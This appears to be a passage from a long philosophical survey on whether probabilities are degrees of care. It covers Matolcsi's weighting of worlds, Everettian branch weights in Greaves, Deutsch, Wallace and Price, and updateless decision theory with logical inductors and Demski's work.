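*Probabilities are not the right concept* describes someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi finds it appealing to call probabilities subjective, but he doesn't want to treat this belief like a preference for vanilla over chocolate. He has looked into many rooms without finding Bigfoot, and knows which animals live where. Given this experience, Solomonoff's prior assigns Bigfoot a very low probability on most universal Turing machines we would think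 of using. But on some contrived machine, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. The choice of machine would stop mattering with unlimited evidence, but Matolcsi has to decide whether to open the door using only the evidence he has now.

If 50% is a degree of care, the man may have miscalculated it. He may weight possible worlds in the ordinary way but have forgotten all the empty rooms he has seen, or have assumed that two possibilities must be equally likely. In that case he is mistaken by his own standards, and we can show him where he went wrong.

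But perhaps he really has unusual weights. Suppose ordinary weights would give Bigfoot one chance in a billion. To reach 50%, he must care about a billion times as much about worlds where Bigfoot is in that room now. This would affect everything he values. If he could arrange for his sister to recover from an illness either in the worlds where Bigfoot is there or in all the others, he would have to be indifferent. Faced with that choice, most people would withdraw the 50% because they would discover that they had no such concern and had been wrong about what they care about.

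Under the care reading, we couldn't identify a mistake made by someone who accepted even this. We could bet against him at even odds, and both sides would consider it a good deal, since each would expect to win in the worlds it cares about. Matolcsi wants a counter-argument to give such a person. The care reading doesn't provide one, and Solomonoff's prior provides one only for people who have already agreed on a universal Turing machine.

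### Matolcsi's allocation of care

Matolcsi also thinks that weights on worlds express care, but doubts that they should favour simplicity. His *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) calls his proposal optimisation with subjective allocation of care. He is a mathematician by training and likes simplicity, but not much more than he likes other qualities, and he could just as well weight worlds by how dramatic, beautiful or good they are. He guesses that about 0.1% of his care goes to mathematically simple worlds, and calls the other weightings "mystical".

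He considers it cheating to start with a simplicity prior, because people find it attractive after seeing physics succeed, which means they have already updated. Suppose a voice from a burning bush told you that this is the most just and merciful of worlds, full of spirits and miracles. He asks whether you would walk away because you had already picked a prior under which you care only about mathematically simple worlds.

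Each weighting contributes a limited amount to his total utility. If he gives one weighting 2% of his care, the best possible outcome by that weighting adds 2%. Learning that the universe has a hundred times as many stars as he thought doesn't raise this to 200%. The limit also prevents a religion with a tiny weight from dominating his decisions by promising an infinite reward.

He then works out where his actions make a difference. The world he sees appears to follow a few simple laws. To affect the most dramatic worlds from here, he needs a story such as a deity who creates simple-looking worlds in order to recruit helpers for dramatic ones. Since he gives simplicity only 0.1% of his own care, he gives the same 0.1% to the idea that a simple-looking world is the best place from which to influence worlds of some other kind. He cuts this to a quarter because such stories are unnatural. The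 two contributions are

simple worlds: 0.1%

all other worlds: 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%

The other worlds therefore account for 0.025 out of 0.125, or 20% of his influence. He lowers this to 10% because he seems to live at a crucial time for simple worlds, but can't tell whether his position is special for the others. He lowers it again to 1% because he has almost no idea what would help a world run by an inscrutable deity. About 99% of his influence is then in worlds weighted by simplicity and similar "naturalistic" considerations.

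Matolcsi says that the figures are made up, and that the initial 0.1% hardly matters because it appears on both sides. If he gave simplicity 1% of his care and also put the chance that other worlds are best influenced from here at 1%, the other worlds' share would still be about 20%. But the result depends heavily on using the same figure for both, since with 0.1% for his care and 1% for the chance, their share would be 71%. When a reader asked why the two quantities should be related, Matolcsi answered that both depend on how strange it is to give mathematical simplicity special value. This is plausible, but it requires judging what beings in other worlds would want, and his own tastes are weak evidence of that.

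Another reader asked Matolcsi what kind of update this is if he has no probabilities. He replied that, for example, "Get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons, and otherwise don't" is a good policy for someone who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them. Updating on seeing no dragons means following the second branch of that policy.

The step that leads to 20% is the same calculation as Bayes' rule. A Bayesian could give simple worlds a prior of 0.001 and the others 0.999. If simple worlds always look simple, and the others look simple with probability 0.00025, then a Bayesian who sees a simple-looking world gives the others a probability of 20%. This calculation also made the best umbrella policy agree with updating.

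Matolcsi, by contrast, still cares about the other worlds as much as before. One of Dai's readers had asked what a probability of nearly 1 for tails could mean to an altruist who still cares about people in the heads worlds. One reply was that a probability measures influence as well as care. After tails, the altruist cares about the heads worlds as much as before but has lost the ability to help there. If Omega's offer gives them a way to help, they can take it.

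The steps from 20% to 10% and then to 1% aren't Bayesian updates. A Bayesian would leave the probability at 20% and say that one's actions matter less in those worlds or have unknown effects there. Matolcsi's final percentages combine likelihood with stakes. For example, he estimates that existing religions account for about one part in 10,000 of his influence. He starts from 20% and divides by 100, to get 0.2%, because a God who hides behind simple physics but still sends a few prophets is a very specific hypothesis. He then divides by 5 because his actions would matter less if a religion were true, and by 3 because the religions he knows leave out much of what he values. Neither of these last two reasons makes a religion less likely to be true, and he warns that the result isn't really a probability.

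Matolcsi also worries that he can choose weights until he gets the answer he wanted, a danger illustrated by one of his own examples. Scientists find two theories equally plausible. On both, there are a million worlds, each with a different value for some physical constant. On theory A, all of them can support life. On theory B, only one can, but which one is left unspecified. Observers who count the worlds that can support life would give B a chance of about one in a million, which Matolcsi finds too low.

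If only worlds with life matter to the decision, his weights give theory B a share of 8.3%. He gives 0.5 to the living worlds of both theories together, nearly all of which belong to A. He then adds 0.05 for those of A alone and 0.05 for the one living world of B, so B gets 0.05 out of 0.6. He chose 0.05 because the result sounds about right, but his rule requires only that the two narrower weightings together get less than the broad one. Each could have been anything up to 0.25, which would have allowed B a share of up to 25%.

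### An objective measure, or none

One response to these difficulties is to return to the view that some worlds are more real than others, whatever anyone prefers. Elias Schmied's *PSA* (2026) attributes this view to Max Tegmark, Jürgen Schmidhuber and a proposal known as UDASSA, and says that the measure is usually a simplicity prior. If this is right, the man with unusual weights is wrong about Bigfoot, because worlds with Bigfoot in that room make up a tiny part of reality. We would also have a reason to expect the world to look simple. But Dai's complaint remains, since we have no information about how real each world is, and we would still have to choose a machine on which to measure simplicity.

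A simplicity measure also rewards strange behaviour. To reproduce what a particular person sees, a program must specify both the laws of nature and where in the universe to look, so moments that are easy to locate get more weight. In Matolcsi's example, a civilisation builds a bigger obelisk than any of its rivals, so that "beside the largest obelisk" becomes a short description of its location. This makes its people more real if the measure is objective. But if the weights express how much one cares, Matolcsi can decline to give those people extra weight, because he doesn't care about obelisks.

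Schmied thinks such results count against simplicity priors, but he also finds care unmotivated because he thinks probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on preferences. He proposes doing without a measure. An agent would count how often each possible next observation occurs across every possible reality, then divide each count by the total to get probabilities.

The usual objection is that every such sum is infinite, and one infinity can't be greater than another of the same size. Schmied takes his reply from Toby Ord's 2025 paper *Evaluating the infinite*, which uses hyperreal numbers. These include infinite numbers that follow ordinary arithmetic, so infinity plus 1 is greater than infinity, and one infinite total can be a third of another.

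A reader objected that counting fails even for a biased coin, whose outcomes have unequal probabilities. Schmied answered that he wants to add up whole universes, and that within each one an agent can use whatever measure its physics provides. He accepts that his proposal doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance in randomly moving matter and might vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Matolcsi's scheme can set them aside because almost all of them see only noise, so a mind with orderly experiences has almost no influence on the weightings that consist mainly of such brains.

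The result also depends on the order in which one adds up the worlds. Suppose that infinitely many worlds are rainy tomorrow and infinitely many are dry. If one lists them alternately, the share of rainy worlds approaches half as the list grows. If one lists two rainy worlds for every dry one, the list contains the same worlds, but the share approaches two thirds. An agent that adds up worlds in this way could get any probability of rain by choosing a suitable order. Schmied concedes that this leaves his proposal extremely ambiguous. He suggests that the only principled order may be one given by a universal Turing machine, which might bring back some version of a simplicity prior. The agent would then have a measure again, and would still have to choose the machine.

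## Quantum branching, where care is proposed in place of chance

In quantum mechanics, an electron's spin can be in a combination of "up" and "down", each with a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of seeing a result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so a physicist may predict that a detector will read "up" with probability 0.9. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that both results occur. On his interpretation, the universe branches, and the detector reads "up" in one branch and "down" in another, with a copy of the physicist in each. The state before the measurement determines all of this, so it is unclear what could have a probability of 0.9.

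The theory still gives each branch a weight, which is its squared amplitude. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposes that these weights measure how much a rational agent cares about each of its future branches. She imagines an experimenter, Alice, who knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another "down". Some Everettians think Alice should still feel uncertain about which successor she will become. Greaves replies that one can be uncertain only about a fact one doesn't know, and Alice knows all the relevant facts.

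Greaves borrows her account of care from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In his view, what matters in survival is that someone in the future is connected to you in the right way, for example by memory and character. If two people will be connected to you like this, you have the usual reason to care about both. Greaves uses the weights to balance their interests against each other, since Parfit's account doesn't cover that.

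Suppose "up" has weight 0.9 and "down" has weight 0.1, and someone offers Alice a bet that wins $20 on "up" and loses $100 on "down". With utility equal to dollars, the bet is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

so she accepts. An ordinary gambler would do the same sum, but would expect to win or lose. Alice expects one successor to gain $20 and another to lose $100, and she accepts because she cares nine times as much about the first.

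Greaves argues that choosing still has a point even if every outcome of a bet happens, because the branches in which Alice's successors win or lose come about only if she takes the bet. She therefore has a real choice between taking it and refusing it.

### Deriving the weights from rationality

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rationality requires Alice to use these weights, and David Wallace developed the argument. The argument begins with branches of equal weight. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005) gives a simple version of this step, though Wallace keeps the unpublished paper online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it.

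Suppose Alice can receive a banknote either on "up" or on "down". Before she can spend it, a device erases every trace of the result and of her choice. Both choices then lead to the same future, with one branch where she has a banknote and one where she doesn't. She should therefore be indifferent between them, which means caring equally about "up" and "down". Wallace describes a simplified universe whose branches have no weights. In quantum mechanics, the two futures match only if the branches have equal weight, since otherwise one choice would put the banknote in the heavier branch.

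Deutsch extends this result to any number of equal branches, so each of ten branches counts for a tenth. To deal with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, he links the electron to a second system with ten possible states. Nine of these states go with "up" and one with "down", and each has weight 0.1. Alice can then measure the spin by measuring the second system. She has ten equal branches, nine where she wins $20 and one where she loses $100, so the bet is worth (9 × $20 − $100)/10, or $8.

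To conclude that the bet is also worth 8 when Alice measures the electron directly, Deutsch needs an axiom that Wallace calls Measurement Neutrality. It requires an agent to be indifferent between two bets with the same measured quantity, quantum state and payoffs, even if the measurements are carried out differently. This looks harmless if Alice will find herself in only one branch, because she then has no reason to care how the detector works.

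Greaves thinks the axiom is less plausible on her own reading, where all the successors are real and Alice may care how many there are. The direct measurement seems to produce two branches and the indirect one ten. If Alice cares equally about every successor, which Greaves calls Egalitarianism, the bet is worth −$40 with the direct measurement and $8 with the indirect one. She would then violate Measurement Neutrality, but calling her irrational for that would assume what Deutsch set out to prove.

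Greaves rejects Egalitarianism because there is no definite number of branches. Branches form through decoherence, in which parts of the quantum state stop interfering with one another. The boundaries between branches are only approximate, and one can divide the state more or less finely. A slightly different division may change the number of branches enormously while leaving the total weight of "up" at 0.9.

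Other rules fail for the same reason. Suppose Alice squares each weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two branches, "up" counts for 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Dividing the "up" branch into nine branches of weight 0.1 each lowers its total to 0.9.

Greaves concludes that we should accept the Born rule as more or less a basic principle of rationality, supported by the lack of sensible alternatives. On this view, the Deutsch–Wallace argument shows that the principle is coherent, but it won't persuade someone who doubts the principle. Greaves concedes that one could consistently refuse to care about weight. But she thinks the ordinary view of chance is no better off, citing David Papineau's point that there is no agreed explanation of why we should act on objective probabilities either.

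### Caring about the pattern across branches

Price rejects this comparison in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008). We normally give little weight to an unlikely misfortune because we are confident that it won't happen, so the person who would suffer it probably won't exist. In an Everettian universe that person does exist. Greaves therefore needs a reason to discount the interests of people who are certain to exist.

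In Price's example, a shark has bitten off his right leg, and surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy. He accepts the small risk that the operation will go wrong. Then he learns that the surgeons will instead copy his whole body, give him the copy's good leg, and leave a legless twin in another ward. He is much less happy with this plan, and telling him that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't seem to help.

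Price argues that an agent can care about anything real, which in an Everettian universe includes the whole set of branches. Maximising the weighted sum is only one way to rank such sets, and an agent who ranks them differently isn't necessarily irrational. For example, a parent could leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six and $1,000 to the seventh. The second option leaves no child worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair. Alice may similarly object to making one successor pay $100 so that another can have $20.

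This objection amounts to denying separability across branches, which one can do while still using the quantum weights. Suppose Alice values a bet at its weighted average, minus half the average distance of the payoffs from that average. Her bet has an average of $8, and the payoffs are $12 and $108 away from it, so the average distance is 0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × $108, or $21.60. The bet is worth $8 − $10.80, or −$2.80, to her, so she refuses it. This Alice always prefers more money in any branch, and she satisfies Measurement Neutrality because dividing a branch more finely doesn't change the bet's value. But how much she values an extra dollar in one branch depends on the payoffs in the others.

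Wallace discusses a similar challenge from Adam Elga. Someone might prefer being a physicist to being a musician, yet prefer a future in which some of their successors are physicists and others are musicians to one in which all are physicists. Wei Dai's UDT agent had the same kind of preference, since it preferred getting different fruits in two worlds.

Wallace replies that such cases often leave out part of the outcome. For example, he may prefer to toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets his last piece of chocolate, rather than give it to the friend he likes more, because the toss is fair. "Getting the chocolate fairly" can then count as a separate outcome. He admits that some contrived cases remain, but thinks they don't matter for everyday decisions. But if the description of an outcome may include what happens in other branches, almost any ranking can be made to fit expected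 utility, and the axioms no longer exclude much.

Greaves had anticipated that someone might rank whole quantum states arbitrarily. She compared this to an arbitrary ranking of lotteries, which ordinary decision theory forbids even when the ranking is consistent. Price answers that an ordinary lottery has only one real outcome, so there is no wider reality for the agent to care about. In a 2007 panel discussion, Greaves suggested another difference, that Alice's successors are all Alice, while a parent's children are different people. Price replies that decision theory doesn't require an agent to experience the outcomes it cares about. For example, someone on their deathbed can still choose what will happen to their family.

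Price is right that quantum mechanics doesn't require Alice to add up the branches. But she would find it hard to ignore the weights altogether. If she judged each action by its worst branch, nearly all actions would look equally bad, because almost any disaster happens in some branch of tiny weight whatever she does.

### Why frequencies would count as evidence

Much of the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of frequencies. If the theory gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and about 900 out of 1,000 electrons are "up", this supports the theory. An Everettian expects every possible sequence of results to occur in some branch, including 1,000 "downs". If the branch weights only measure how much an agent cares about each branch, it is unclear why seeing 900 "ups" should support the theory more than seeing anything else.

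Everett's theory is far too easy to confirm if an observer gives her result a probability of 1 on the theory because it was certain to occur somewhere. Suppose Alice gives Everett's theory a probability of 0.01, and gives 0.99 to a version of quantum mechanics with a single world and real chances. She measures the spins of ten electrons, each with equal weight on up and down. The sequence she sees had a probability of 1/1,024 on the single-world theory. If she gives it a probability of 1 on Everett's theory, her probability for Everett's theory rises to about 0.91, whatever the sequence was.

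Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, calls this Naive Conditionalization and rejects it. Under her own rule, Extended Conditionalization, Alice multiplies her probability for each branching theory by the weight it gives to the observed result, just as she would multiply by a chance. The ten equally weighted spins then leave Everett's theory at 0.01. But suppose she splits her probability equally between two branching theories, one giving "up" a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and then sees nine "ups" and one "down" in a particular order. The first theory gives that sequence a weight of about 0.0387 and the second about 0.00098, so her probability for the first theory rises from 0.5 to about 0.975.

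To justify Extended Conditionalization, Greaves treats updating as a choice of policy. Before the measurement, Alice chooses what each successor will believe on seeing each result. She bets according to how much she cares about each branch, so if she chooses any other rule, a bookmaker can offer her bets that together lose money in every branch. Extended Conditionalization also gives her successors the most accurate beliefs on average, weighting branches by care. This is the accuracy argument that Greaves and Wallace had given for ordinary updating, with care in place of probability. Updating is the best policy here for the same reason as in the umbrella case.

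### Whether updating returns as a separate requirement

The policy argument shows what Alice would want her successors to believe, but Greaves considers the objection that this gives them no reason to believe it. How much someone cared about a branch yesterday seems irrelevant to what you should believe today, and if an experiment was done before you were born, you didn't exist to care about its branches.

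Greaves's main reply is that after the measurement, but before looking at the detector, each successor really is uncertain which branch she is in. The successor therefore has ordinary probabilities, and Greaves thinks requiring these to match the weights is no worse than requiring a gambler's beliefs to match known chances. The policy argument then shows that Alice wants her successors to believe what they should believe anyway. Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, goes further and argues that the possibility of this uncertainty is essential to confirmation and decision in a branching universe.

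The reply brings back a requirement on belief that doesn't follow from how much Alice cares. One could avoid this requirement by insisting that successors carry out the plan Alice chose, but that demand for dynamic consistency also needs a defence. Alice's probabilities for the rival physical theories are not degrees of care, since Greaves describes her as uncertain in the ordinary sense about which theory is true.

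In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Myrvold (2008) offer an account of confirmation that doesn't assume that the universe branches. The evidence for quantum mechanics is itself in question, so one can't assume the theory when deciding what counts as evidence for it. According to Greaves's talk *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007), the method builds on decision theory due to Savage and de Finetti that makes no assumptions about physics. De Finetti had shown that someone who thinks the order of results in a long series of trials is irrelevant will bet as if each result had a fixed but unknown chance, and will normally learn about that chance from the frequencies. Greaves and Myrvold argue that statistical evidence can confirm a branching theory in the same way as it confirms a theory with chances.

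Dawid and Thébault (2014) describe this approach as assigning the branches basic weights that are not probabilities, and they argue that the Deutsch–Wallace approach cannot account for the evidence. *Is the Deutsch Wallace theorem redundant*, a reply to them, presents their argument as a dilemma in which the theorem is either redundant or in conflict with the general practice of inferring chances from frequencies. The reply disputes both alternatives. Redundancy is a real worry for anyone who hoped to derive the role of the weights from rational choice alone, because an agent who already treats the weights as chances when weighing evidence hardly needs a proof that it should bet according to them.

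Greaves's care is also less updateless than Dai's. Suppose Omega uses a quantum coin with a weight of 1/2 on each side. Before the toss, Alice cares equally about both successors, so she wants the one who sees tails to pay the $100. But on Greaves's account, both successors are later stages of Alice, and neither is a later stage of the other. The weights determine how the successor who sees tails should divide her care among her own future branches, which don't include the one where Omega pays $10,000. Unless she cares about that branch for some other reason, she refuses, as an updating agent would.

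### Weights that are not a matter of taste

Scott Garrabrant could give no objective reason to prefer his weights on possible worlds to those of someone who cared only about worlds with an orbiting teapot. Everettians can do better, because the weights of their branches come from the quantum state. They still need the principle that one should care in proportion to weight. The weights also cover only the branches of a single quantum universe, so they don't determine how much to care about worlds with different laws, or what probability to give quantum mechanics before seeing any evidence. But two Everettians who accept the principle and agree about an electron's state must give its "up" branch the same weight. An Everettian who says 0.5 when the weight is 0.9 has made a mistake about physics, and on Greaves's account of evidence, repeated measurements can reveal it.

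## A reasoning system that chooses policies instead of updating

An engineer building a UDT agent can't get its weights on possible worlds from a quantum state, so the engineer needs another source for them. The agent also needs ways to search through policies and to handle mathematical facts it hasn't worked out. It must also determine what follows from its own output in any world that contains a copy or a prediction of it. An updating agent faces easier versions of these tasks.

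| | Agent that updates | Agent that chooses policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A prior that evidence gradually outweighs | A prior, or a valuation of combined outcomes, that stays fixed |
| Search | Actions for the one history it has observed | A response to every history it might observe |
| Mathematics | Whatever it has proved so far | Some answer to which facts the starting point already contains |
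| Its own output | Consequences given what it has observed | Consequences in every world with a copy or prediction of it |

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the difference with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and tosses it a few times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. On heads, Omega asks for $10. On tails, it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads.

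### The number of policies

Suppose the agent sees ten demonstration tosses, which have 1,024 possible sequences. A policy assigns one of two responses, pay or refuse, to each sequence, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. An updating agent compares just two actions after seeing one sequence.

The best policy may still be simple. Suppose that if the eleventh toss lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after the same ten demonstration tosses. If h of those ten were heads, the probability of heads on the eleventh is (h + 1)/12. Paying is worthwhile when this probability is below 10/11, so the agent should pay unless all ten were heads, which makes it 11/12. The agent can find this policy by considering one sequence at a time, updating on the ten demonstration tosses but not on the eleventh.

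Suppose that on tails, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the sequences it might have seen. Under the prior, paying after ten heads costs 83 cents on average and brings in several dollars. The best policy is to pay whatever the demonstration tosses show. Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT treats evidence as an updating agent would exactly when Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account.

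An agent can therefore avoid most of the search if it knows which of its responses affect each other's value. If the 1,024 sequences formed 512 pairs, with links only within pairs, it would compare four joint responses per pair, or 2,048 in total. With groups of 16, it would compare about 4.2 million. If a predictor responded to the whole policy in some complicated way, the agent could still have to consider all 2¹⁰²⁴ policies.

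Demski and colleagues think nobody can build a powerful agent by settling all its responses in one computation, because an agent has to do new work when it meets a new situation. They study whether UDT agents "tile", meaning that the agents have no motive to change how they decide. For UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once, the proof is short. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself leads to the same outward behaviour as some plan in which it doesn't, so if utility depends only on behaviour, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. But this agent has already compared every policy, so it never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made.

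UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which suits a limited agent better. Its main theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and that the agent expects its responses to be well coordinated. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of a later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

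### Probabilities for mathematics

To compare policies, an agent must work out what each one leads to, and it may not have time to finish the calculation. Suppose cousin_it's agent, which has only a utility function over combined outcomes, considers a policy that leads to (10,000, −100) if a very distant digit of π is even and to (0, −100) if it is odd. One of these lists depends on a false statement of arithmetic, so it isn't the policy's combined outcome in any set of possible worlds. Until the agent has computed the digit, it needs some way to weigh the two lists against each other.

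Wei Dai's reading of weights as care assumed that every possible world is real, and so may contain people to care about. That reason for caring does not extend to any impossible worlds we might add, because nobody lives in a world where an even digit is odd. If the agent has a number for how far to rely on the digit being even, and revises that number as the calculation proceeds, the agent is using a probability, even if we call it something else.

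Standard probability theory can't supply this number, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that gives the digit an even chance breaks the laws of probability, and a bookmaker who has done the calculation can take its money. Demski and colleagues point out that Dutch book arguments assume a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the agent. That condition is hard to apply to mathematics, where inferences are easier or harder to make rather than simply known or unknown.

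Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a weaker standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give a shorter account in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probabilities on a given day are the prices at which it will buy or sell these shares. The agent is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that is quick to compute and risks only a limited amount can earn unlimited profits from it over time.

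Suppose each day the agent prices a share in "the next digit of π is even" at 30 cents, while about half the digits turn out to be even. A trader who buys one share a day gains about 20 cents a share on average, so the trader's total profit grows without limit. To be a logical inductor, the agent must eventually price these shares at about 50 cents when it can't yet compute the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors also learn to predict theorems before they have proofs, find patterns in data given enough time, and come to trust their own reasoning.

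An agent without empirical probabilities could use such prices to estimate the value of its policies. It would then have probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about the consequences of its policies.

### Working out what one's own output leads to

A UDT agent doesn't know what it will do until it has finished calculating. But as LessWrong notes, it knows something about its own behaviour, just as you know you are unlikely to walk straight into a wall. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why an agent that is part of its environment has to reason about itself in this way. The agent is made of the same pieces as everything else, so it can't treat itself as an indivisible thing outside the world it is modelling.

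*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that this can go wrong even in a trivial problem. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and uses a logical inductor to estimate the outcome of each choice. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bet is void if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent relies on the market price and takes the $5 every time, so the trader never loses money.

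One remedy is to make the agent try each action at random now and then, so that it learns that taking the $10 brings $10. But a random action could be disastrous, and the agent draws the wrong conclusions about predictors from these trials. Suppose the agent gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5, and the predictor knows exactly what the agent knows. Neither can foresee the random trials, so the prediction is the same whichever action a trial selects. The agent learns that taking the $10 always adds money, comes to take it nearly every time, and misses the larger reward. Readers replied that the trivial problem needs no random trials if the market's prices are consistent with propositional logic and everything the agent has already proved, but this doesn't solve the problem with the predictor.

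An agent can do better if its designers build the predictor into its model of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests such an agent on Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor. The opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses a probability of taking only the opaque box and evaluates that policy as a whole. Taking only the opaque box is best if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and taking both is best below that, which implies that the other box holds $1. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently found the best policy. But the agent had full information about the rewards, and its policy was a single number, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could discover for itself which parts of the world predict it.

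### Going back to before the mathematics

Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. A UDT agent should refuse if its prior already includes the digit, and pay if its prior gives odd and even a probability of 1/2 each. So the prior must also specify which mathematical facts the agent counts as known.

An updateless agent's prior must contain some mathematical truths, because the agent needs arithmetic to compare policies, but it can't contain all of them, because no finite agent could work them out. cousin_it's remark that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is "already updateful" refers to this difficulty. Suppose a logical inductor prices a sentence at 40 cents and then finds a proof of it. The price rises to about $1, much as an ordinary agent's probability of tails rises to 1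 when it sees that the coin landed tails. An agent that compares policies using today's prices has therefore already updated on every theorem it has proved.

The second problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can cost the agent money. The agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, while a much more powerful predictor considers both equally likely. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets $100, provided the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which is worth $57.50 on average. But the agent learns to take the $10 every time, because when the bit is 1, it can't control what it would have done if the bit had been 0, and when the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff. People solve similar problems when they refuse to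 answer a question even though they have nothing to hide, so that refusing won't give them away when they do have something to hide.

A Bayesian UDT agent would solve this problem by going back to its prior for the bit. A logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to, because its later prices don't follow from its early ones by conditioning. Its early prices can also be almost anything. *Logical Induction* uses the result that a logical inductor remains one after certain changes to finitely many of its prices, since those changes can't affect its long-run guarantees. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's "prior" terrible, and doubt that the agent should keep commitments it would have made based on it.

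Another problem is that a logical inductor can't assign probabilities to its own complete states of belief. Thinking changes an agent's beliefs, so its policy must assign an action to every such state it might reach. At any time, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists them all is far longer than any of those sentences, so it has none. Bayesian Logical Induction, an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat, adds rules for these long sentences so that changes in the inductor's probabilities can be treated as Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further consistency rules, this will allow a version of UDT 1.0 for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. They say an earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski in 2023 produced a version of UDT that isn't very good.

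### Wyeth's objection

Cole Wyeth objects to the aim as well as to the technical difficulties. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that a prior is just a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. Wyeth thinks updating agents can usually tolerate a flawed prior, because he expects reasonable priors to reach agreement as evidence comes in, but a UDT agent keeps its prior for good. After a week of conversations with people who work on UDT, he found no agreement on how early that prior should be. The strongest version uses a prior from before the agent existed, in case someone examined its code when deciding whether to create it. If the agent also used its early beliefs about mathematics, it might follow a stupid strategy forever because some of those beliefs were wrong.

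The objection is weaker for ordinary problems. If payoffs are local and observations are fixed, a UDT agent recovers from a bad prior exactly as fast as an updating agent, because both take the same actions. The additional danger comes from imagined worlds whose payoffs depend on what the agent does in the actual world.

Demski describes such a world, called Lizard World, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Its inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward agents whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. Suppose an agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of 0.001, and the lizards pay $10 million to anyone who would refuse Omega on Earth. Under the prior, refusing is then worth $10,000 and paying Omega is worth about $4,945, so the agent refuses, even after it is certain that it lives on Earth. A prior broad enough to learn from will probably include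 many strange worlds like this.

The point about mathematics doesn't depend on such worlds. An agent that evaluates its policies using mistaken mathematics may miscalculate even how it should respond to a proof of the mistake.

Wyeth concedes that a carefully built prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent knows enough. His alternative is an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and commits itself to policies using everything it knows at the time. It could handle Newcomb-like problems it had anticipated. But if it could rewrite itself freely from the start, it might make foolish commitments while it knew almost nothing. It might also keep modifying itself until nobody could understand its policy. It would at least use all the mathematics it knew whenever it made a commitment.

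### Updating after a delay

In another of Demski's examples, Omega asks for $100 every week because of a single coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. A UDT agent pays forever, because always paying has the same ratio of benefit to cost as paying once. Demski suspects that you would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

He considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent always follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time if it had been updating. That earlier time moves forward without limit, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account. For example, suppose that in week t it uses its beliefs from week t/2, and the coin lands against it in week 10. From week 10 to week 19 those beliefs don't include the toss, so it pays ten times. From week 20 they do, and it stops. If Omega tossed a new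 coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because the beliefs it uses would never include the latest toss.

This agent isn't dynamically consistent. In week 9, it would want its later self to keep paying after week 20, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents wouldn't rewrite themselves either. The 2025 paper provides such theorems, although the one for UDT 1.1 requires the agent to choose its whole policy at once. His other reply is still relevant. An agent with a broad prior may rewrite itself out of ignorance, because its reason for doing so is only as good as the prior it comes from.

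Another way to make UDT learn is to use a prior with few links between worlds. Demski accepts that endless muggings or lizards are possible, so such a prior may require the agent to believe something false. Nobody knows whether a prior can be rich enough for general learning and still lead the agent to pay Omega when the coin is new.

Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor suggested treating a policy as a bargain between the hypotheses in the prior. A hypothesis like Lizard World, which demands a lot from other worlds, might then get less from the bargain than its probability would suggest. But in a single counterfactual mugging, the world where the agent pays gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to agree. Demski describes this part of his proposal as hand-waving.

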